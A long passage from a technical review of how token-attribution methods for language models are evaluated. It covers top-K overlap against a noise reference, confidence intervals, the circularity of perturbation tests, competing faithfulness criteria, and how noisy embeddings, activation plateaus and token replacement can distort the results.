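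The test assumes that the scores are independent and roughly normal. Using the same noise vectors for every token breaks independence, although Goldwasser and Hooker found that their procedures remained valid under mild correlation. An evaluator cannot keep adding draws until the test passes, because repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a separate sequential test for adding draws this way.

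### From one prompt to many

Averaging over many prompts can distinguish a method's score from chance even when no single prompt can. A random ranking of seven tokens has an expected top-3 overlap of 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.23 per prompt. Over 100 such prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.023, so an average overlap of 0.67 would be about ten standard errors above chance.

That calculation tests whether the method beats chance. The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate how precise the average score is. From a set of 200 prompts, a program draws 200 at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their scores. It repeats this several thousand times, and the range covering the middle 95% of the averages is a 95% confidence interval.

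The program should resample whole prompts, not tokens. Tokens in the same prompt are not independent, because a method that leaves "James" out of its top 3 must put another token in. If the dataset has 50 prompts that differ only in the athlete's name, the prompts are not independent either, so it is better to resample groups of similar prompts.

To compare two methods, the program should use the same resampled prompts for both and compute the difference between their average scores each time. Suppose method A averages 0.62 and method B 0.58 on 200 prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their separate intervals overlap, at about 0.585 to 0.655 and 0.545 to 0.615. But both methods probably score low on the same prompts. If the per-prompt difference has a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval for the average difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.07, which excludes zero.

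When prompts vary in length, averaging the raw overlaps and the chance levels across prompts, then correcting for chance once, is more stable than correcting each prompt separately. Separate corrections give extreme results for very short prompts. With K = 3 and n = 4, two top-3 sets must share at least two tokens, so the only possible corrected scores are 1 and −0.33.

An average can also hide how the scores are distributed. Han and Kim found that recovery of a DNA pattern was usually close to either 0 or 1, so a mean near 0.5 described almost none of the sequences. They recommend also reporting the share of cases above 0.5.

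Comparing overlap between models requires more caution than comparing methods on one model. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for disagreement between two gradient-based methods. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME ranked in the same order rose from 56% to 79%, although the penalty used neither method. A higher overlap on one model may therefore mean that its features are easier for any method to rank.

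### Overlap scores in published work

Published scores give some idea of what to expect, though none of them were measured against a noise reference. Krishna and colleagues compared methods on a classifier of news articles, with K = 11, a quarter of the average text length. Gradients and gradient × input had an average overlap of 0.61. The chance level for a text of average length is 0.25, so the chance-corrected score is about 0.48. This is only moderate agreement for two methods that both start from the same gradient.

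Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which Krishna and colleagues describe as disagreement on more than 90% of the top features. But a random ranking of 44 words would average 0.02, so a score of 0.09 would be about four times chance.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* reports that attribution methods with higher top-3 overlap also tended to improve translation more. It feeds attribution maps from a trained translation model into a smaller one and uses BLEU, a standard score for similarity to a reference translation, to measure the improvement. Across methods, BLEU correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with overlap@3, the top-3 overlap between the original maps and those of the paper's imitation network. Its correlation with KL divergence over the whole map was only 0.27 to 0.56.

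This suggests that the top few tokens carry most of the useful information in a translation. But the paper compares only eight attribution methods, so a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.98. A high overlap@3 can also be easy to achieve. In the attention maps of one model, mBART, the last source token consistently had the highest score, so an imitation that always picked that token would get at least one of the three right.

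Proietti and colleagues used the Jaccard index to compare the words that matter for two tasks: predicting the next word, and using a language model's internal vectors to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. When the sets of top-ranked words covered up to 10% of the total attribution, the index was about 0.1 to 0.2. For sets of equal size, that would be a top-K overlap of 0.18 to 0.33.

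The two tasks shared more of their important words than chance would explain. These figures look low, but random sets of the same sizes had almost no overlap. With larger sets, the index stayed at about 1.5 to 2 times the random level until the sets covered 80% of the attribution. At 98%, it was above 0.8, mainly because the sets then included most of the text.

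## Does agreement with the reference show that an explanation is faithful?

High overlap with the reference shows that a method picks the tokens that affect the output most when each is changed alone. It shows that the explanation is faithful only if this sensitivity is what an explanation should describe, and no overlap score can test that assumption.

### The circularity objection

Ju and colleagues object on these grounds to every evaluation that changes the input and records the output. Any such test, like a deletion metric, is itself an attribution method. Comparing another method with it measures how similar the two are, and nobody has shown that either is faithful.

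*Noiser* presents much the same calculation as the noise reference, but as an attribution method. Overlap with the reference therefore measures how far two attribution methods agree, which doesn't show that either is faithful. If a researcher used gradient × input as the reference and found that LIME had a top-K overlap of 0.50 with it, most readers would conclude that the two methods partly disagreed, not that LIME was half faithful.

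In practice, a test can favor the methods that resemble it. Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with a BERT classifier that labels sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative with 86.4% accuracy. They compared leave-one-out with two other attribution methods, Marg and HEDGE. Marg replaces a word with many alternatives and averages the results, giving more weight to alternatives that BERT rates as likely. HEDGE splits the sentence into smaller and smaller spans and scores each span by replacing all the other words with padding tokens.

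They then graded the methods with tests that modified words in three different ways. "Area" is the area under a plot of the model's probability as more words change:

| Test | Measure | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete important words | Area (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace important words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
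| Replace important words | Area (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| Pad unimportant words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
| Pad unimportant words | Area (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Leave-one-out scored best when the test deleted words, Marg when it replaced them with BERT's suggestions, and HEDGE when it used padding. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare attribution methods.

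The evidence is weaker for HEDGE than for the other two methods. The padding tests changed the words that a method ranked as unimportant, so they measured something closer to sufficiency, and HEDGE came last in all four tests that changed the important words. It may therefore have won because the padding tests measured something different, not because of the padding itself. (The AOPC figures for padding can't be falls in probability, because the areas show that the model stayed confident. They are presumably the probability that remained.) The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg is clearer evidence, since only the type of modification changed and both measures agree. But one of Marg's leads is only 0.013, and the experiment covers a single small classifier, so it shows that the type of modification can determine which method wins, but not that it usually does.

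### Choosing settings to get a winner

A researcher could exploit this flexibility deliberately. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat it as an optimization problem. Let F(e, a) be the score that a test with setting a gives to explanation e, with higher scores better. To make method m look good, the researcher picks the setting that solves:

$$\max_{a\in A}\;\Big[F(e_m,a)-\sum_{m'\neq m}F(e_{m'},a)\Big]$$

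The set A contains only settings that other researchers would accept, so nothing in the published paper looks wrong. In one example with images of handwritten digits, the test replaced parts of the image with uniform noise. Saliency, which scores pixels by gradient size, came first with 20.23 (lower is better), ahead of Kernel SHAP with 23.94 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with 25.19. When the test blurred those parts instead, LRP moved from last to first with 19.31, and the other two scored 22.96 and 24.87. Both replacements are common in the literature.

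Three noise scales, three output-change measures, signed or absolute changes, and five values of K already give 90 versions of a noise reference, each easy to defend. If two methods are about equally good, some versions will probably favor one and some the other.

As a safeguard, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose comparing methods by their ranks across many settings instead of their scores in one. Averaging the ranks over Ju and colleagues' six tests gives 1.67 for leave-one-out, 2.00 for Marg and 2.33 for HEDGE. Leave-one-out never finished below second, which is easy to miss when the results are read separately. But the average depends on which tests are included. If there had been seven padding tests instead of two, with the same ranks in each, HEDGE would have come first. Researchers therefore still have to choose which settings to include, ideally in advance.

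### A reply: some references depend only on the model's behavior

The best reply to the circularity objection is that some attribution methods rest on fewer assumptions than others. If adding noise to "LeBron" lowers the probability of "basketball" from 0.80 to 0.10, that drop is a fact about the model, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what attention weights mean or a rule for dividing credit inside the network.

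This is why *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out scores as its reference. These scores satisfy implementation invariance, which requires two models with the same output for every input to have the same attributions. A small example shows that LRP methods can violate this requirement.

Take f = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the credit equally whenever the model multiplies two quantities. If the model computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the last multiplication joins x₁x₂ and x₃, so each gets 12. The 12 for x₁x₂ then splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the model computes x₁(x₂x₃) instead, x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each:

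| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, model computes (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, model computes x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either model | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The grouping doesn't affect the output, but it determines whether x₁ or x₃ gets the most credit. Leave-one-out gives all three inputs the same score because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

The same thing happened in trained networks. You et al. built two simplified attention networks that had identical weights but multiplied the same matrices in a different order. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores matched perfectly. This direct test isn't possible in real transformers, which, unlike these networks, have a softmax between the multiplications.

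A noise reference also satisfies implementation invariance, because it uses only the model's outputs. This is an advantage over AttnLRP as a reference. But invariance doesn't identify one correct ranking, because different rankings can all depend only on the model's behavior. In the example above, noise of a fixed size on x₁ changes the output by 12 times the noise, since x₂x₃ = 12. The factor is 8 for x₂ and 6 for x₃. The noise reference therefore ranks x₁ first at every noise level, while leave-one-out has a three-way tie. If the noise is proportional to each input's value, all three factors become 24 and the tie returns.

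Integrated gradients are another example, in a trained network. They are implementation invariant, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37 in the simplified networks.

The reply also assumes that an explanation should describe behavior. The two ways of computing x₁x₂x₃ produce different intermediate results, 6 in one case and 12 in the other. Someone studying how a network calculates its output may want an explanation that reflects this difference. We therefore can't settle every question about faithfulness with a reference built from outputs alone, although this wouldn't justify AttnLRP's equal split.

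### When the reference loses to the methods it grades

Leave-one-out scores and deletion tests both rely only on a model's outputs. If outputs were enough to judge faithfulness, the two should agree about which methods are good. You et al. compared them on BERT classifiers for SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences, and IMDB, which contains much longer reviews. They tested AttnLRP against CP-LRP, an older variant that treats the attention weights as constants and passes no credit through them.

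For the deletion test, they removed words twice, once from the least relevant up and once from the most relevant down. The gap is the average output in the first case minus the average in the second, so a good ranking has a large gap:

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Gap, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
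| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP was much closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP was, but AttnLRP had the slightly larger gap. You et al. describe AttnLRP as generally better on such tests, although on IMDB CP-LRP had the larger gap and the two methods had almost the same correlation with leave-one-out.

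The top row matters more for anyone using a single-token reference. On IMDB, leave-one-out had less than half the gap of either LRP variant. A method that copied the reference perfectly would therefore do far worse on the deletion test than CP-LRP, even though CP-LRP's correlation with the reference is only 0.26. One likely reason is that reviewers often repeat their verdict in a long review, and the deletion test eventually removes every statement of it.

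A noise reference also disturbs one token at a time, so it could have the same weakness. An evaluator can check this by running the deletion test on the reference's ranking. If the tested methods score better than the reference, low overlap may mean they identify important tokens that the reference misses.

The table also gives some support for single-token references. Attention rollout and integrated gradients were far from leave-one-out and had the smallest gaps on both datasets. Agreement with the reference separated good methods from poor ones on the deletion test, but it couldn't reliably order the two best.

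You and colleagues also used the reference in a way that doesn't require it to be the truth. They replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's, one layer at a time, and looked for changes in both correlation and gap. The largest gains on both measures came in several middle and late layers, which suggests that AttnLRP's rule goes wrong there. In this experiment, the deletion test supported the reference.

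### Noiser's results as a test case

*Noiser* adds noise to embeddings, and the main tests used to evaluate it, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, also disturb embeddings. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a good score reflects the method's quality or its resemblance to the test.

These are Zhao and Aletras's softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose two methods both rank "like" and "movie" as the top two words of a review, but one gives most of the attribution to "like" and the other to "movie". Deleting both words gives the two methods the same score. The soft tests can distinguish them because how much of each token they remove depends on its attribution score. For a token with a score of sᵢ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps each entry of the embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness test keeps each entry with probability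 1 − sᵢ.

For generated text, the change in output is the Hellinger distance H between the next-token distributions before and after. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no words in common. With H₀ as the distance when every embedding is zero, the two scores are:

$$\text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{removed}}}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;H_0-H_{\text{kept}})}{H_0}$$

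If H₀ is 0.9, removing the important parts gives a distance of 0.6, and keeping them gives 0.3, then both scores are 0.67. *Noiser* adds the two as log ratios to random attributions:

| Task | Noiser | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completions | 1.81 | 0.59 (gradient × input) |
| Word pairs separated by a distracting sentence | 5.07 | 3.01 (occlusion) |
| Generated biographies | 5.58 | 3.67 (occlusion) |

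These leads are large, but they come mostly from one of the two tests. *Noiser* has the best Soft-NC in all 18 combinations of model and task, but the best Soft-NS in only nine. In one combination, its Soft-NS is the lowest of all ten methods. In the word-pair task, eight of the nine competing methods each have the same scores, to four decimal places, on two Gemma models of different sizes. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the comparison for at least one of those models is unreliable.

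A different method did best on the judge-model test: occlusion, which hides part of the input and records the change. When the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, saw only the half of each prompt's words that occlusion ranked highest, it guessed the original answer for 51% of prompts, compared with 45% for *Noiser*. When any of the judge's top five guesses counted, the rates were 63% and 60%. Occlusion also needed the fewest words for a correct guess, with LIME second and *Noiser* a close third. The paper nevertheless concludes that *Noiser* consistently beats the other methods on this success rate.

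*Noiser* thus did best on tests that disturb embeddings, and occlusion did best on tests that remove words, as Ju and colleagues would predict. But resemblance between method and test can't be the whole explanation, because Soft-NS also disturbs embeddings and *Noiser* led on it only half the time. The two methods may also have different strengths, and these results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

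### How reliable are the soft tests?

Zhao and Aletras checked their tests by measuring how often each one ranked a real attribution method above random scores for the same text. Soft-NC did so 52.9% of the time and Soft-NS 46.2%, compared with 39.4% and 34.9% for ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The soft versions are clearly better, but choosing at random would get 50%. Ties may lower these figures, since they count as failures, and averages over many texts can still reveal differences that single texts don't. The check also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores, which is plausible but is part of what an evaluator wants to find out. Early in the project, Zhao and Aletras also tried a version of the test with Gaussian noise, but abandoned it because it performed worse.

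A larger problem is that methods that keep more of the text have an advantage. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, random scores kept an average of 80 words of a film review, because many of those scores were high. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and two other gradient-based methods kept only 18 to 21 words. On Soft-NS, the random scores got 0.132 and the gradient-based methods got 0.086 to 0.089. Only the paper's own method beat the random scores, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

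The proposed fix is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target π:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. Raising them to the power α = 0.5 gives 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20, which average 0.53. The order stays the same, but the test keeps more of each embedding. Two methods with the same π keep the same share of the input on average. The final score combines the results for many values of π.

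With this correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models in the main experiment. But random scores averaged 0.779 on Soft-NC for the Llama model, ahead of attention (0.768), ReAgent (0.761) and value zeroing (0.766), which blanks one token at a time inside the model. The correction removes one unfair advantage, but real methods still don't consistently score better than random. We don't know whether *Noiser* would keep its lead, because the comparison didn't include it.

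### Faithful to which claim?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but that a list of important tokens doesn't specify which claim it makes. It could mean that the output depends on these tokens, that these tokens are enough to produce the output, or that the scores predict what happens when each token changes. Each claim needs a different test, so the tests discussed so far may be measuring different things.

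They prove that such tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant, but removing both lowers the output by 19. Three explanations choose different pairs of features:

| Top two features | Fall when removed (higher is better) | Fall when only these remain (lower is better) | Overlap with the leave-one-out top two |
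|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 19 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 13 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 14 | 0.00 |

The last column follows from the single-feature effects but is not part of their example. The explanation that matches the reference perfectly scores worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The one with no overlap is best on comprehensiveness and nearly best on sufficiency. These figures contain no random error, so more data would not resolve the conflict.

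To compare tests, Shanklin and colleagues break each one into three parts: the changed inputs it uses, its assessment of each change, and the way it combines the assessments. Comprehensiveness, for example, removes the chosen tokens and measures how much the output falls, which gives a single assessment and leaves nothing to combine. Shanklin and colleagues also require that the model's outputs not influence which changes the test makes. Each assessment may use only the outputs for the original input and one changed input. The final step may use only the assessments, and if these are single numbers, raising one must never lower the combined score. The explanation must affect either the choice of changes or the assessments.

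The obvious way to write top-K overlap with a noise reference is to assess whether each of the method's top K tokens is also in the reference's top K. This doesn't fit a framework that allows only one changed input per assessment, because whether a token is in the reference's top K also depends on how much the output changes when noise is added to each of the other tokens.

It does fit if the ranking moves to the final step:

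1. **Changes:** pick a token i at random from the whole prompt and add noise to its embedding, giving a changed prompt x′.
2. **Assessment:** record three things, namely the size of the change |s(x) − s(x′)|, the token's position i, and whether i is in the method's top K.
3. **Combination:** average the changes for each token, find the K tokens with the highest averages, and report the share of them that are in the method's top K.

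Here, s is the log-probability of the target. Shanklin and colleagues allow assessments with more than one entry, since one of their examples records pairs of numbers. Overlap fits their framework partly because the rule for single numbers doesn't apply to it. Under that rule, a larger change for a token outside the method's top K could not lower the score, but with overlap it can, by pushing one of the method's tokens out of the reference. A reference based on KL divergence doesn't fit, because KL divergence compares whole distributions and the framework describes the model's output by a single score.

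The listed metric most similar to top-K overlap is the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which adds noise to all of a method's top K tokens at once and averages the absolute change in the output. PGI needs no reference ranking. With ten draws, it takes ten noisy passes per method, whereas building a reference for the LeBron James prompt takes 70.

For weak, independent noise, the reference's top K is also the set with the highest possible PGI, because the change from perturbing several tokens together is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squared scores. Unlike top-K overlap, PGI falls further when a more important token is missing. With the invented scores for the prompt, this formula gives "LeBron", "James" and "sport" a PGI of 2.75. Replacing "sport" with "of" lowers it to 2.54, and replacing "LeBron" with "of" lowers it much more, to 1.81, but top-3 overlap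 is 0.67 in both cases. PGI is still a perturbation test, so the circularity objection applies to it as well.

### Matching the test to the use

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between tests should depend on what people will use the explanation for. Their case study is the notice American lenders must send stating the principal reasons they refused someone credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose these reasons.

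Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payment and the recent applications. But correcting an error in either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than any other single correction. A notice meant to help applicants find errors should arguably name those two factors, though there is a reason to keep the Shapley ranking if the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between the two rankings, and they point out that ranking by single corrections would assign no importance to two problems if either was enough to trigger the same penalty.

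By the same reasoning, a noise reference suits an engineer who wants to know which single word's embedding most affects an answer when disturbed, because it measures exactly that. It does not suit an auditor checking whether a hiring model relies on gender. A CV might reveal gender through a first name, a pronoun and membership of a women's sports club. Because any one of these clues may be enough for the model, all three could fall outside the reference's top K. An attribution method that correctly ranked them at the top, as the auditor needs, would then score lower on overlap.

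## Can a model's response to noisy embeddings be trusted?

A model's response to noisy embeddings can be trusted only in part. A noisy embedding almost never matches a real token, so it is off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. If the output changes a lot, the token may have been important, or the unfamiliar vector may have disrupted the rest of the computation. If the output hardly changes, the token may be unimportant, or the model may have compensated for the noise.

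### Noise hides a token without erasing it

A token can still be identified from its embedding after strong noise is added. Suppose the noise is three times as long as the embedding of "LeBron", roughly the level used in causal tracing. In units of that embedding's length, the noisy vector is 3 away from "LeBron" and about √(3² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 3.3 away from an unrelated token with an embedding of the same length. If embeddings have 4,096 entries, the gap between these distances varies by only about 0.02 between noise samples, so a program that looked up the nearest embedding would recover "LeBron" almost every time.

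Language models don't perform such a lookup, and ordinary training never shows them vectors like this. When noise lowers the probability of "basketball", the model has failed to use information that is still in the vector. If the noise had no other effect, this would work as well for a ranking as removing the token. But the noisy vector also takes part in the rest of the computation, where it may draw attention away from other words. Noise on "of" is likely to be a problem because the model makes its prediction at that position and carries the input embedding forward through the layers. Some of the noise can therefore reach the final vector directly, even if "of" has no bearing on the sport.

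A side effect of the noise could change the top K only if it altered some tokens' scores more than others. In the invented reference, for example, a disruption that added 0.7 to the score of "plays" would raise it from 0.5 to 1.2, just above "sport" at 1.1.

### Noise compared with token replacement

The main evidence that noise disrupts more than it should comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They repeated the restoration step of causal tracing using two corruptions, Gaussian noise at three standard deviations and swaps of key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, which kept the corrupted prompt ordinary text. One pair swaps the baseball player Honus Wagner with the football coach Don Shula in a prompt about which sport he plays. The models were versions of GPT-2, GPT-J and a four-layer toy model, none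 with more than about 6 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The two kinds of corruption often gave different results about which parts of a model matter. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise made GPT-2 XL's feed-forward blocks around layer 16 look especially important. With replacement, that peak was two to five times lower and barely stood out. But when GPT-J did addition and subtraction, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, and for multiplication the two peaks were nearly equal.

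In another task, GPT-2 small had to supply a later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1745. Judged by logit difference, five of the model's 144 attention heads looked helpful under noise and five under replacement. Three heads were in both sets, an overlap of 0.60 where chance would give about 0.03, although Zhang and Nanda describe the sets as mostly disjoint. The larger problem was that noise also made three heads look harmful, while replacement made none look harmful.

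To find out why the results differ, Zhang and Nanda examined GPT-2 small as it completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the answer, "Mary", from earlier in the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Zhang and Nanda see this as a sign that noise breaks the mechanism. But the split could also be a normal response to missing information, because without the giver's name, the sentence gives no reason to favor either "John" or "Mary".

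A follow-up experiment is harder to explain that way. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the heads that normally steer the copying heads. This brought back the full preference for "Mary" after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), which suggests that the noise also affected the copying heads by some other route. They call their evidence tentative, but they recommend token replacement whenever a suitable token exists.

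All of this concerns a model's internal components, so it is an inference that noise also distorts a ranking of input tokens, though one result comes close to testing it. For factual prompts, the researchers compared how much they could restore at the last token of the subject's name with how much they could restore at the middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, the ratio of last to middle was 1.22 with replacement and 0.77 with noise, so the last token mattered more than the middle tokens under replacement but less under noise. But this experiment corrupted the whole subject and measured recovery, whereas a noise reference corrupts one token and measures damage.

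The experiments also don't show how the results depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda credit the 2023 paper with finding that a model can still answer correctly when the noise is slightly weaker, but that paper keeps the noise at three standard deviations throughout.

Researchers still differ in whether they use noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses Gaussian noise at three standard deviations. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that generate mathematical formulas, avoids noise because of the off-distribution problem and substitutes values from other real inputs. Direct comparisons of the two approaches on current large models are hard to find.

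### Plateaus: when noise has too little effect

Noise can also make a token seem less important than it is, because small random disturbances have surprisingly little effect on models. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took internal vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 small and gradually rotated them in random directions. The KL divergence of the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, then rose. Random noise 0.84 times as long as the vector would rotate it by the same angle. When they started from artificial random vectors instead, the output changed immediately. They call the flat region around a real vector an activation plateau.

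Plateaus seem to depend on more than a vector's rough statistics. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial vectors from components that an interpretability tool had extracted from the model. These vectors resembled real ones in some tests but had no plateaus around them. The model can therefore respond differently to noise near real inputs than near artificial ones.

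The effect of a disturbance also depends on its direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, disturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens. Gaussian noise with the same spread in every direction changed the output far less than disturbances of the same length that followed the natural variation of the model's vectors. They also corrected the earlier study's conclusion that the model was especially sensitive to movement toward other real vectors. Much of that effect arose because moving toward another vector subtracts part of the original one. Once they removed this component, real directions had only slightly more effect than random ones with the same natural variation.

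Larger and newer models also have plateaus. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from one prompt's internal vector to another's for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the output typically stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly and then levelled off again. The jumps became sharper with more parameters and more training, and models with random weights had almost none. Gemma models were an exception.

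If input embeddings behave in the same way, weak noise could give a crucial word a score close to zero. These experiments didn't test input embeddings, since they all disturbed vectors that had already passed through at least one layer. But there is some reason to expect plateaus around embeddings too. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that plateaus become more pronounced as the distance between the disturbance and the measurement grows, and a noise reference has the whole model between the two.

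Models can also compensate for damage to the text itself. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models often still answered correctly, although accuracy fell as the damage increased. Restoring clean values at the damaged positions had the largest effect in early layers, while restoring them at undamaged positions mattered more in later layers, which suggests that the models were by then relying on information from the rest of the prompt. In the running example, a model might infer the hidden word "sport" from "plays" and "professionally", so a low score for "sport" would not prove that the model does not normally use it.

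Training affects this resistance. After Garg and Beck fine-tuned a small model on damaged number sequences, it could still get half its answers right with 90% of the numbers damaged, up from 40%. Its accuracy on clean sequences did not measurably fall. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that makes models degrade more slowly when Gaussian noise affects their embeddings. We therefore can't use raw noise scores to determine which of two models relies more on a word, because one model may be more resistant to noise.

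### Making the disturbance more natural

The easiest remedy is to limit the noise, as *Noiser* does by stopping before the prediction changes. This keeps each vector close to a real token, but it makes plateaus a bigger problem.

Another option is to match the noise to the natural variation of real embeddings, which takes no more passes than ordinary noise. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues drew noise with the same mean and covariance as the model's token embeddings and found that it still damaged the output enough for causal tracing. Results from Lee and Heimersheim suggest that such noise may also escape a plateau at a shorter length, though they tested internal layers. The noisy embedding is still more like the sum of two tokens' embeddings than the embedding of a single token.

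Replacing a token with another real token solves that problem, and ten replacements per token take as many passes as ten noise draws. But the score depends on the replacement. Changing "sport" to "game" might barely change the prediction, while changing it to "role" might remove "basketball" from the likely answers. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a prompt about political leaders. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden shows what depends on which leader is named, but not what depends on the person being a leader. Similarly, swapping one basketball player for another would make the name look unimportant.

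Replacement doesn't guarantee natural text either. If "LeBron" becomes "Honus", the prompt is about a "Honus James" whom the model has probably never encountered. Replacing the whole name would avoid this, but the test would no longer rank "LeBron" and "James" separately.

### Letting a model write the replacements

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) automate replacement with an "editor", a second language model that rewrites the tokens an attribution method ranks as most important. The editor starts by replacing the top 10% with words meant to change the first model's answer. If the answer stays the same, the editor rewrites 20%, then 30%, up to 50%. The best attribution method is the one that needs the fewest changes.

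To see whether the edited texts looked normal, they measured how improbable each text was to the model under test. They counted a text as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. About 1% of normal sentences would fail this test. The figures below are percentages of altered film-review sentences, for tokens chosen by gradient size or by KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP:

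| What happened to the tokens | General-purpose model, gradient size | General-purpose model, KernelSHAP | Fine-tuned model, gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest editor rewrote them | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Largest editor rewrote them | 8.3 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 81.4 | 0.3 |
| Blocked attention | 80.9 | 74.1 | 0.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 99.8 | 0.6 |

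For the general-purpose model, an instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma, almost every text with mask tokens was abnormal. Deleting words selected by KernelSHAP produced strange text four times as often as deleting words selected by gradient size. A deletion test may therefore partly compare how odd the remaining sentences are. The experiment didn't include noisy embeddings, so it doesn't show how often a noise reference would rely on off-distribution inputs.

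The near-zero rates for the fine-tuned model are weak evidence that the altered sentences were natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to unnatural text. Their detector relies on that sensitivity, so it may have missed sentences that were just as unnatural.

The choice of replacement also affected which attribution methods did well. With the general-purpose model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the methods, while deletion, masking and blocked attention gave rankings that correlated poorly. With the fine-tuned model, all the approaches largely agreed.

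One result supports noise references. Weak noise measures gradient size when the evaluator ignores the direction of the change, and choosing tokens by gradient size required the fewest edits for the fine-tuned model on film reviews. With the smallest editor on short reviews, this meant changing 33.5% of the tokens on average, compared with 40.5% for gradient × input and 44.6% for random choice. The advantage was smaller for the general-purpose model (41.4% against 44.8% for random choice), and no method consistently beat random choice when that model classified news articles.

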